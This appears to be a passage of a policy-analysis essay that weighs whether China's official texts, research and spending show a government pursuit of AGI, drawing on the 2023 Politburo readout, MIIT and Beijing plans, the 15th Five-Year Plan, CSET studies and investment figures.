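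The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate supports this reading by noting that OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, so Chinese leaders may have been thinking mostly of large language models. Chan likewise thinks that the term means something like general-purpose AI in the few Chinese policy documents that contain it. ChinaTalk's Believer answers that AGI was what everyone was talking about that spring, and that leaders who used the term in such an important meeting must have discussed human-level AI. This is a guess about a closed meeting, and a doubtful one, because the Politburo was also dealing with the housing market, local charging networks and a weak recovery in demand.

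William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science and technology at Georgetown's CSET, think doubts about the term rest on a misconception. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, they said that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. It literally means "general artificial intelligence". Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but had kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand the abbreviation "GAI". Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the English and Chinese terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They concluded that both countries have the same end goal.

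Other Chinese texts support them on how the term is used. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey in a Chinese automation journal, puts "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" after the term. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, led the work on *工业大模型技术应用与发展报告1.0*, an industrial report from December 2023. The report defines the term as the ultimate goal of AI development, a system that can understand, reason, create and cooperate socially. The drafters added that large models still lacked complete reasoning and cognition, so ChatGPT did not qualify under their definition.

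A Chinese stockbroker's note from the day of the readout, *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), also explained the term as AGI, meaning machines that think like people and can do many kinds of work. But the analysts seem not to have expected anything so ambitious to follow, since they recommended that investors look at smart cars, smart home appliances and smart care for the elderly, among other sectors.

Hannas and Chang are right that *tongyong rengong zhineng* is the normal Chinese term for AGI. But interchangeable terms can both be vague. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, a philosophical article on the term, Liu found that technical writers had no consistent definition of it and that promoters exaggerated what the technology could deliver. An official who uses "AGI" and the Chinese term as synonyms may mean a machine that can do any desk job, or just a better chatbot. Evidence from thousands of documents about how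 people usually write can't settle what the Politburo's drafters had in mind.

### Ranking official texts

For problems like this, specialists on Chinese politics first rank texts by authority. They then look at how lower-level bodies interpret the phrase, because those bodies have to turn it into projects and rules.

88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* explains that Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, divided Chinese sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. Swaine used these categories to study how China reacted to the American "pivot" to Asia, and placed many kinds of signed articles and low-level commentary among the non-authoritative sources. Some commentaries in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, are signed Zhong Sheng, a pen name that sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". According to The China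 Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), Swaine at first treated these commentaries as quasi-authoritative but later described them as at best a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source.

Applied to AGI, the ranking looks roughly like this:

| Kind of text, from most to least authoritative | Whose view it carries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech or Politburo readout | The top leadership | The April 2023 readout |
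| Central Committee or State Council document | The Party centre or the cabinet, which expect lower bodies to act on it | The 2017 plan for AI |
| *People's Daily* commentary | The leadership in a formal editorial, but sometimes only the writer in an opinion piece | The 2023 article on specialised and general AI |
| Journal article | Its authors, and to some extent the journal's editors | The survey by Miao and colleagues |
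| Scholar's essay | The scholar | Gao Wen's 2025 essay on AI |

Where a text was published doesn't settle how authoritative it is, as Gao's essay in the *People's Daily* shows. Gao directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a large research centre, and once briefed Xi on AI. *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* describes the world as in transition from weak AI to strong AI, and ChinaTalk's Believer cites this as evidence of a race. But Gao wrote the essay under his own name, and it appeared on page 9. It is good evidence of what a well-connected scientist believes, and some evidence of what Xi may have heard, but it did not commit the leadership to anything. The same caution applies to signed articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal.

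The ranking is only a rough guide. 88 Bar warns that Miller and Swaine were concerned with foreign policy, not domestic issues. China Heritage's *Analysing the Chinese Leadership in an Era of Sex, Money and Power* traces the method to analysts of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and says it had both shortcomings and notable successes when outsiders had little other information. Chinese media have changed a great deal since then.

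Interpretations by lower-level officials also need to be treated with care. Allison's point about organisations applies in China as much as in Washington. A ministry that receives a vague instruction may use it to justify projects it already wanted, so its actions are better evidence of its own view than of what the leadership meant.

### The newspapers' explanations

A couple of months after the meeting, the *People's Daily* ran an opinion piece whose title repeated the Politburo's wording on developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The writer contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which uses a particular set of algorithms for particular tasks. ChinaTalk's Skeptic treats the article as the Party's clarification of the readout and concludes that the Politburo meant systems that can do several tasks. The article described such systems as still at an early stage.

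The passage that Chan quotes supports this view less than the Skeptic suggests. The *People's Daily* writer described general AI as "also known as strong AI" and able to generalise and draw inferences as people do. Chinese researchers use "strong AI" for AGI. For example, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Gao co-wrote, has the Chinese for "strong AI" in its original title where the English title has "artificial general intelligence". But the writer's example of general AI is a system that combines text, images and speech, recalls relevant experience when given a new task, and solves it creatively. An enthusiastic reader could have recognised much of that in the best models of 2023.

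Heide notes that the *Economic Daily*, a state-run newspaper, quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition also goes beyond a chatbot that can do many things, because it includes autonomy. Neither newspaper gave a date or had the authority to define the term for the Politburo. Together, the two texts suggest that official writers were explaining a concept close to AGI without clearly separating it from the products that had made it fashionable.

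### The industry ministry's project call

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) used the term four months after the readout, when it invited companies and research bodies to compete on "future industries". MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) covers four fields: the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The ministry planned to shortlist applicants, give them up to two years to complete their tasks and then have outside testers check the results. It promised no sum of money in the notice, although ChinaTalk's Skeptic describes this as a funding round. The ministry asked nominating bodies to give applicants more support, including money.

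The ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse, which suggests that it saw AGI as one promising industry among several. A government that expected AGI to transform the economy within a few years would probably not have given the two the same status. But the category was for immature technologies, which fits AGI better than it fits chatbots that millions of people were already using.

The detailed list of tasks, *通用人工智能揭榜挂帅任务榜单*, has 12 entries. Four cover chips, computing clusters, datasets and software for managing risks. Another four are large models for language, speech, vision and combinations of these, and the rest are applications in manufacturing, public services, science and information security. The ministry wanted a language model that performed well on more than 30 benchmarks and worked in car dashboards, robots or voice assistants. None of the tasks was to build a system that could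 match people at nearly all intellectual work.

The Skeptic says that the ministry wanted clusters of just 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, by 2025. That number was actually the minimum, but two other targets suggest that the ministry wasn't imagining anything much larger. It wanted each training chip to perform at least 500 trillion operations a second, and each cluster to exceed 500,000 trillion. A cluster of 1,024 such chips would perform 512,000 trillion, just over the requirement. American companies had clusters of around 100,000 chips by early 2025, about a hundred times as many. The Skeptic was therefore right about the scale, at least for this programme, though companies could still build larger clusters without the ministry. One project call isn't enough to show whether China's spending amounts to a pursuit of AGI.

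### Beijing's measures

Beijing's city government acted faster than the ministry, releasing measures on *tongyong rengong zhineng* within weeks of the Politburo meeting. It translated the term as "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" in the English text (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023). Of the 21 measures, six deal with computing power and data, five with large models and related technology, six with applications and four with regulation.

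Measure 11 is clearly about AGI in the ambitious sense. The city wanted to develop a basic theory of AGI and explore new routes to it, including general-purpose agents, AI with a physical body and systems inspired by the brain. Yet in the section on applications, the city promised "AGI technologies" for answering questions about government services, assisting with medical diagnosis and supporting bank customers. It expected to start using these technologies during its 2023 to 2025 plan, so here the term has to mean something like the large models of the day. Officials had used one term for both a distant research goal and products they could buy, so no single translation is correct for the whole document.

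According to Heide's account of the measures and a companion plan, the city's main concerns were computing power, security and alignment. Officials called the need for computing power "urgent" and planned to pool capacity through Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre, with more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. They also wanted security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion, and more research on "intent alignment", which means getting models to do what people intend. Heide points out that this is a central part of safety research at some leading AI companies, so at least some of the city's drafters were following the field closely.

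The measures also continued work the city had already begun. It had backed an institute for *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2020, three years before the readout, and already had a plan to become a world centre for AI. The Politburo's wording gave it a good reason to speed up and a fashionable title for the measures. A year later, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) named the 2023 measures as one of its foundations and set out uses for large models in schools, hospitals, courts, broadcasting and censorship. The city wanted to have three to five advanced foundation models and 100 excellent models for particular industries by the end of 2025.

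### What the readout can show

The readout is strong evidence that China's leaders wanted officials to pay more attention to general AI models. It ranks at the top of the scale, and a major city and a ministry acted on the subject within four months. It is much weaker evidence that the leaders expected AGI. The sentence contains no date, definition or promise of money, and leaders who were merely impressed by ChatGPT would have been about as likely to approve it as leaders who expected human-level machines within a decade.

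The mention of risks also doesn't show that the Politburo feared losing control of AI, since other official concerns are enough to explain it. That same month, China's internet regulator had drafted rules requiring security assessments for generative AI before public release. Jiang and Feng reported that the regulator wanted to keep out content involving subversion, violence or pornography. When MIIT listed risks a few months later, it named poisoned training data, software vulnerabilities and harmful or biased output.

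### Why counting mentions misleads

Analysts sometimes try to get around the ambiguity by collecting every official use of the term and looking for a trend. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* shows how this can go wrong. Its evidence includes a June 2025 meeting at which MIIT called for both "general large models" and models for specific industries. The Chinese for "general" is again *tongyong*, but here it only distinguishes a model with many uses from one built for, say, steelmaking. The article also presents the State Council's August 2025 "AI+" policy as making AGI a national goal, although Chan found no direct reference to AGI in it. The article quotes the term from the 2017 plan but later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

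Translation can also change how often "AGI" appears. The Beijing government's English version of its 2023 measures uses "AGI" repeatedly in its headings. CSET's translation of the 2024 plan uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in the title of the same measures, although Hannas and Chang, who work at CSET, argue that the Chinese term means AGI. An analyst searching English translations for "AGI" would conclude from the first document that the city was enthusiastic about it, but would find no mention of it in the second.

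A falling count can be just as misleading. MIIT's *关于组织开展2025年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), a later round of the future-industries competition, covers quantum technology, atomic-scale manufacturing and clean hydrogen, but has no field for AGI. The ministry was still interested in large models, and ran a separate AI competition that year. The term was gone from the title of the guide for applicants, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), but the ministry's hardware demands had become more ambitious, and it asked for training chips with at least 90% of the performance of the world's advanced ones by 2027.

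## Whether China's plans, research and spending show a pursuit of AGI

Because counting uses of the term proves little, analysts also look at the Chinese government's plans, the country's scientific research, and what its banks and companies fund. They have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, described AGI as a top-priority project of the Communist Party. Earlier that year, ChinaTalk ended its staged debate by judging that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy.

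### The case that China is not racing

The Skeptic argues mostly from the absence of a single, enormous Chinese AGI project. If China's leaders thought AGI was close and would decide their contest with the United States, they would probably gather chips, money and researchers into one. The Skeptic could point only to an "AI megaproject" that, in the years after the 2017 plan, spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects.

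The success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025 gave China's leaders a clear opportunity to change course. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who says the company is aiming for AGI, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks. But hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and Li's annual work report later promoted wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. The government had also shown that it was willing to delay the release of AI products. Baidu, a search company, demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but could not offer it to the general public for months, until the internet regulator had finished its rules and granted a licence.

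Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached the same conclusion in The Wire China in 2025. They saw no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project and found it unclear whether the top leaders wanted AGI. They also wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and saw current methods as a promising step toward it but probably not enough. This would be important evidence of officials' views, but they named none of the advisers, so readers have to trust the claim.

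### The case that AGI is central to Party strategy

Jamestown bases its argument on a sequence of events that starts with the 2017 plan. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones". In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), led by Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision expert who had returned from the University of California. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in general AI in 2023, the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai announced a programme covering several branches of AGI in April 2025. Jamestown treats the last event, the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, as the point when AGI entered long-term national planning.

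BIGAI is the best evidence in this sequence. Its backers put AGI in its name two years before ChatGPT, when the term was much less fashionable, so they were not copying a trend. The competitions are weaker evidence because both had "application" in their titles, and Anhui offered subsidies to winning projects that moved to the province, as a local government might for any industry.

Jamestown also answers the Skeptic's point about applications, arguing that the Party wants both useful AI and AGI because useful AI brings growth and legitimacy, while frontier research could bring AGI under Party control. A Chinese plan full of applications therefore doesn't show that the leaders are indifferent to AGI. That is a fair point, but calling AGI a top priority implies that the leaders would give up other goals for it. Advanced chips are scarce in China, and a chip running an application for customers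 can't be used to train a bigger model at the same time. Jamestown cites no decision in which officials sacrificed applications for AGI.

Jamestown's reading of Xi is also strained. It calls his remarks at the Politburo's April 2025 study session a tacit endorsement of the idea that AGI is attainable. In CSET's translation of the readout, Xi wants AI work to be "strongly oriented toward applications". A contributor to the *Forum* on the session run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, noted that the readout doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or large language models. If leaving AGI out counts as endorsing it, it is hard to see what Xi could have said that would count against Jamestown's view. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older-school specialist in computer vision, and the Politburo could have invited someone else if it had been eager to hear about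 AGI.

### What the AI+ plan asks for

The State Council set out the AI+ plan in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a high-ranking document addressed to every province and ministry. Jamestown infers from it that the State Council has "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark" and tied AGI to dates in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

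The State Council's dated targets for AI concern adoption. It wants more than 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It also wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035, but gives no number for this goal. China could meet both numerical targets with AI no more capable than the models of 2025, if enough people used it.

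Most of the document goes through sectors one by one, including farming, childcare, real estate and emergency rescue. The State Council wants AI to create new jobs and to do work that is dangerous or hard to recruit for. It mentions the risk to employment and proposes to steer innovation toward areas that create many jobs. If it expected machines to match people at nearly all intellectual work within ten years, it would need a much larger response than this.

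Two passages fit Jamestown's interpretation better. In one, the State Council supports basic theory, new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration". In the other, it wants breakthroughs in technology for very large computing clusters. These measures would help a country trying to reach AGI, but they would also help one that wanted better and cheaper chatbots, and the State Council never mentions AGI or indicates which goal it had in mind.

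### AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The Chinese government's *15th Five-Year Plan* is a better test because it came out in March 2026, five months after Jamestown's analysis. Its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

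The Chinese term in this clause probably refers to something that did not yet exist. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Johanna Costigan takes it to mean general-purpose AI, but hundreds of millions of people were already using general-purpose AI, so the government had no need to explore pathways to it. The drafters also promote general-purpose language models separately in the next sentence.

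More usefully, Costigan also notes that AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's priorities. She infers that officials see AGI as a worthwhile goal for researchers that will take some years, but do not want the country to stake its future on it.

The plan's wording supports her. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, advanced materials and a few other priorities, but it promises only to explore AGI. It promises feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which American companies had already built, as it does for a research station on the Moon. The chapters on AI set no target for what a model should be able to do by 2030. The wording is stronger in a list of frontier research, where the government intends to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence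 system", but this is listed under brain science, not AI.

The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complains that the most important invention in history got less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and concludes that the drafters probably did not understand what AGI meant. They may have understood it and thought it was far off. The length of a passage is also weak evidence by itself. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, also writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. AI had clearly become far more important to Chinese planners, but most of those mentions concern its uses. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise concludes that the priority was to spread practical applications across the economy.

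The clause still supports Jamestown's argument. A government with no interest in AGI could easily have left it out, as the State Council had done seven months earlier. It is decent evidence that Chinese planners considered AGI possible and worth researching, but weak evidence that they expected it by 2030, because the rest of the plan would make little sense if they had.

### How CSET sampled Chinese research

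Scientific papers might reveal more than government plans, since they record work that scientists have done. In 2023, Hannas, Chang and two colleagues at CSET examined papers that Chinese scientists had published between 2018 and 2022 to find out whether China's stated interest in AGI was genuine.

The researchers first listed a dozen research areas that they considered steps toward AGI, including reasoning, memory, learning from few examples, robots that learn from their surroundings, and chips modelled on nerve cells. They also listed large language models but did not focus on them. They then searched Chinese and English databases for papers in these areas, and excluded pure neuroscience and papers that only used AI to analyse brain data.

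To find papers they had missed, the researchers scored each paper they had and, if it scored three or more, searched for other work by its authors. A paper received two points if an expert considered it significant, and one point each for a good journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. After more searches by institution, funding code and prominent scientist, and several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Of these, 61 discussed AGI without focusing on any particular area.

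Hannas and his colleagues concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine. They reported that five Beijing institutions accounted for 587 of the papers, or 70%. That share is probably too high, because 587 is the sum of the institutions' separate totals, and a paper with authors at two of them would count twice.

This study can't show how much of Chinese AI research was aimed at AGI, because the team left out thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and face recognition. They acknowledged that the 850 papers they selected did not represent Chinese AI research as a whole, and that outsiders could not reproduce the expert judgments used to select them. They also did not run the same search on another country, where it would very likely have turned up hundreds of papers on robot navigation and machine reasoning. This would be true of the US or Britain,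 whatever their governments thought about AGI. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the study's likelihood ratio for the claim that China's leaders believe in AGI is not much above 1.

The papers are much better evidence about scientists than about China's leaders. Gao Wen, who has briefed Xi on AI, was among the ten authors with seven or more papers in the sample. But a scientist may work on machine memory because it is interesting, it has medical uses or a funding body has opened a category for it. Such a category needed approval from somebody at the National Natural Science Foundation, not from the Politburo.

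### State-funded routes other than language models

CSET's later work covers institutions and programmes, which are closer to government decisions. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two state-backed projects in the inland city. In 2021 Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to bring AI into the city's industry. The following year, Peking University set up an institute in Wuhan with BIGAI's director, Zhu, as chief scientist. The institute has built what it calls a large-scale social simulator, in which software agents representing people interact in a virtual city.

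In Zhu's theory, a system becomes generally intelligent by acting in a realistic environment, guided by built-in values, rather than by absorbing more text. The simulator is supposed to help with this and also help officials govern. Zhu mentioned monitoring population flows and giving early warning of problems. The National Natural Science Foundation's January 2025 guide to AGI research documents state support by describing work of this kind.

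Hannas and colleagues see Wuhan as a springboard to AGI and say that the national government shares the goal. But a city government could want AI in its factories and a tool for watching crowds even if it had no opinion on AGI. The hardware was also modest. Wuhan's AI computing centre, which hosts the project's large model, had a capacity of 400,000 trillion operations a second in September 2024, equal to 800 of the training chips that the industry ministry had specified in its 2023 project call, if both figures use the same measure. Zhu's approach may need less computing than language models, but nobody had shown that it could produce AGI at any scale. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns Americans against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, which would be easy to do in Wuhan's case.

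The other CSET report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), explains why the state funds such work. It collects statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubted that language models alone would lead to AGI. Zhu compared China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the aim was to reach the Moon. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, thought models would need some form of body in the world. Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice minister of science, said in March 2024 that China must explore multiple routes to AGI.

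These statements make the two camps' disagreement look smaller. The advisers described in The Wire China and the scientists described by CSET both thought current methods were inadequate. The advisers therefore did not expect AGI soon, while the scientists wanted the state to fund alternatives. The two groups could be the same people. A government that listened to them would consider AGI possible, pay for some research toward it and see no reason to hurry, which is roughly what the Five-Year Plan suggests. However, some of the scientists had a stake in their advice. Zhu founded BIGAI on the premise that language models were a dead end, so his institute stood to gain if officials agreed.

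### The pledges of early 2025

Most arguments about Chinese spending include two large sums. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. Soon afterwards the technology company Alibaba said it would spend more than 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years on cloud computing and AI hardware, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade.

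ChinaTalk's Skeptic converts the Chinese pledges to yearly amounts. The Bank of China's comes to $28 billion a year and Alibaba's to $17.5 billion. By comparison, Stargate's backers intended to spend $100 billion a year on American data centres, and capital spending in 2024 was $77.8 billion at Amazon, $75.6 billion at Microsoft and $52.6 billion at Google.

The bank's pledge is even weaker evidence than this arithmetic suggests. It includes loans, which the bank expects to be repaid, as well as bonds, insurance and leasing. It also covers robotics, low-altitude aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials. The Believer replies that the bank's chairman gave priority to computing centres in China's eight designated hubs, and that officials from every major ministry attended the launch. Their attendance shows that AI mattered to the government, but officials interested only in robotics would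 also have had good reason to attend.

Alibaba's pledge was more focused. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was AGI, though he was speaking as the head of a company that sells computing power. ChinaTalk found similar ambitions at several start-ups, but Baidu's chief executive said the most powerful AI was still far from AGI. These executives' beliefs affect how fast China advances, but they are weak evidence of what the Party's leaders believe.

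### Spending by late 2026

Chinese spending then grew quickly. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, adds up the spending plans of major internet companies, state telecom operators, data-centre companies and AI laboratories. It forecasts that their spending on AI infrastructure will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. American investment in data centres was on track to reach about $800 billion in 2026.

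The China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, considers such comparisons too gloomy. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports the forum's estimates. Counting only capital spending by big technology companies, the forum estimates that China will spend one-eighth as much as the United States in 2026. Adding other companies' investment and the cost of training and running models raises the share to about a quarter. The forum's American total is close to Rhodium's figure for data centres alone, so the forum may have counted Chinese spending more broadly than American spending.

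The gap is narrower in data centre buildings and power. 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which individually tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres.

| Measure, 2026 | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending (Rhodium Group) | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 17% |
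| All AI-related spending (China Finance 40 Forum) | $220 billion | $840 billion | 26% |
| Data-centre capacity (SemiAnalysis) | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |

Chinese companies were also straining to pay for AI. According to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than in the whole of 2025. Tencent and Google each put about 40% of their quarterly revenue into AI infrastructure, and both spent more cash than they brought in. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter, about 60% above the pace its 2025 pledge required. HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026) reported that one of Alibaba's cloud executives said in November that AI spending over the next five years would far exceed 380 billion yuan.

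The Skeptic's remark that China had nothing like America's AGI fever had therefore become less true of companies by the end of 2026. A company that spends all its spare cash on computing power must expect a large return, although it could earn that return by selling AI services without reaching AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) had the impression that Chinese AI companies were convinced that AGI was coming but did not yet take superintelligence seriously. Zhipu, for example, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

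The Chinese state has put its own money into things other than AGI. Economists estimate that state-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which relayed a New York Times report in September 2026. That averages less than $8 billion a year. On a visit to a Beijing technology park in February 2026, Xi praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, but the example there was tens of millions of dollars' worth of free computing, which the city provided and companies at the park shared. Rhodium expects that if state investment became more aggressive, it would still go mainly to chips rather than to the laboratories that train frontier models.

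DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan 2026). Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Liang may have exaggerated to attract investors, and he may not want the state as an owner. But if the Chinese government had expected AGI soon and wanted to get there first, it would have had a strong reason to make sure that its best-known laboratory could pay for large models.

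### How chip controls blur the evidence

Low spending on AI chips is a poor measure of a government's belief in AGI when the supply of chips is limited. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If a government can get only 200,000 chips, it will buy 200,000 whether it wanted 300,000 or 3 million, so observers can't tell from the purchase how many it wanted.

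The Believer applies this argument to clusters, saying that China would build larger ones if it had the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small sites and left many of them underused. The Skeptic concludes that China lacked belief in AGI, not chips, because nobody with money or power had brought the chips together.

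The scattering has a more ordinary explanation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, says that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking that anybody needed them. State companies and agencies also preferred to keep their own machines. Allison's model of organisations following their routines would predict this kind of outcome, and it could have happened whether or not the leaders believed in AGI. The leaders' response in the Five-Year Plan is more informative. They ask for a national network that sends work to idle data centres, which would make better use of existing chips and lower costs for small companies but wouldn't produce one giant training cluster.

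Spending rose when chips became easier to get, which also suggests that supply had been holding companies back. Rhodium reports that Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble obtaining chips. In 2026 Chinese factories produced more chips, access to Nvidia's H200 appeared to be easing, and spending doubled. Companies evidently wanted more computing in 2025 than they could buy, so their low spending that year is weak evidence of what they believed. But demand for AI services was also growing, so better supply was probably not the only cause of the increase.

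The controls distort the comparison in another way. Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026 that a unit of computing power cost two to four times as much with Chinese chips as with imported ones. A Chinese company that spends a quarter as much as an American rival may therefore get only an eighth to a sixteenth of the computing power if it buys Chinese chips. The amount of computing power it gets is a better guide to what it can build than its spending, which better reflects how much it wants computing power.

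Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in progress other than AGI both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. A laboratory without enough chips will work on cheap, efficient models even if its founder wants to build AGI, and officials who cannot supply the chips have reason to praise them.

State funding is clearer evidence of Beijing's intentions than chips are, because Washington does not control how much money Beijing gives to DeepSeek. Logan Wright, a co-author of Rhodium's report, thinks finance will probably be a more decisive limit than chips in the long run. If so, low state funding for laboratories becomes stronger evidence against an AGI programme. It isn't conclusive, because more money would do little for a laboratory that can't buy chips.

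### Doubts among officials and scholars

Six weeks after Jamestown published its case for an AGI strategy, the same journal published *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025). The article quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, as saying that large models were overhyped and still some way from being real tools of production. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people generalised from isolated successes and promised too much. Zhu Songchun called the field exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance.

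Jamestown cites Zhu's institute as proof that China is pursuing AGI, and Fu cites his remarks as proof that the elite is sceptical. The institute and the remarks are consistent, because Zhu thinks that AGI is achievable and that most of his colleagues are going about it the wrong way.

Other doubts in Fu's collection have little to do with whether AGI is possible. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, worries that automation will displace workers. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sees no need for every province and city to run the same AI projects, and fears overcapacity and bad debts. Fu calls scepticism about language models the prevailing consensus, but the survey behind this claim dates from March 2023. As Fu acknowledges in a note, that was before China had released its first chatbot, and some of the experts may have changed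 their minds. Collecting sceptics' views also doesn't show how common those views are, just as CSET's collection of AGI papers doesn't show how common AGI research is.

At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi complained that officials always chose the same few things for new projects, such as AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should develop them. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) links the question to concern about falling prices and trade tensions. The party secretary of Guangxi, a province that matters little to Chinese AI, had said that it "cannot be absent" from the industry.

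The question doesn't show that Xi doubted AGI. A leader who thought AGI was imminent would also want chips concentrated where the best researchers were, not wasted in Guangxi. But Xi grouped AI with electric cars, as industries where he worried about overinvestment. That fits the Skeptic's view somewhat better than Jamestown's.

By September 2026 officials were talking about AI in grander terms. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a top official called it the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Officials could say this and still hold a modest view of the technology, because countries also compete fiercely over technologies they don't expect to think. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, said the government saw AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots'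 focus Beijing on national security risks*.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would reconsider its view if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically and changed their tone in public. The shift in resources would be stronger evidence, because a change of tone is easy to make. The following observations would help distinguish the two readings, since we would expect different things under each.

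| What to observe | If leaders are pursuing AGI as a top priority | If leaders mainly want useful AI |
|---|---|---|
| New supplies of advanced chips | Officials steer them to one or two training clusters, and other users go short | Cloud companies divide them between research and paying customers |
| State money | Large sums go to laboratories that train frontier models | Chipmakers, robot makers and local projects get most of it |
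| Targets in official plans | Planners set dates for what a model must be able to do | Planners set rates of adoption |
| Preparation for the effects | Ministries work out how people would earn a living if machines did most desk work | Ministries offer training in AI skills |
| Published research | Prominent AGI researchers abruptly stop publishing | They go on publishing |

The last row is the least reliable. CSET pointed out that countries do not usually share strategic research, so a real AGI programme might leave few papers for outsiders to count. But there could also be few papers because researchers stop publishing when they join companies. Chips are easier to track. SemiAnalysis could track China's data centres individually, and a cluster of several hundred thousand advanced chips would be hard to hide from people who count buildings and power lines.

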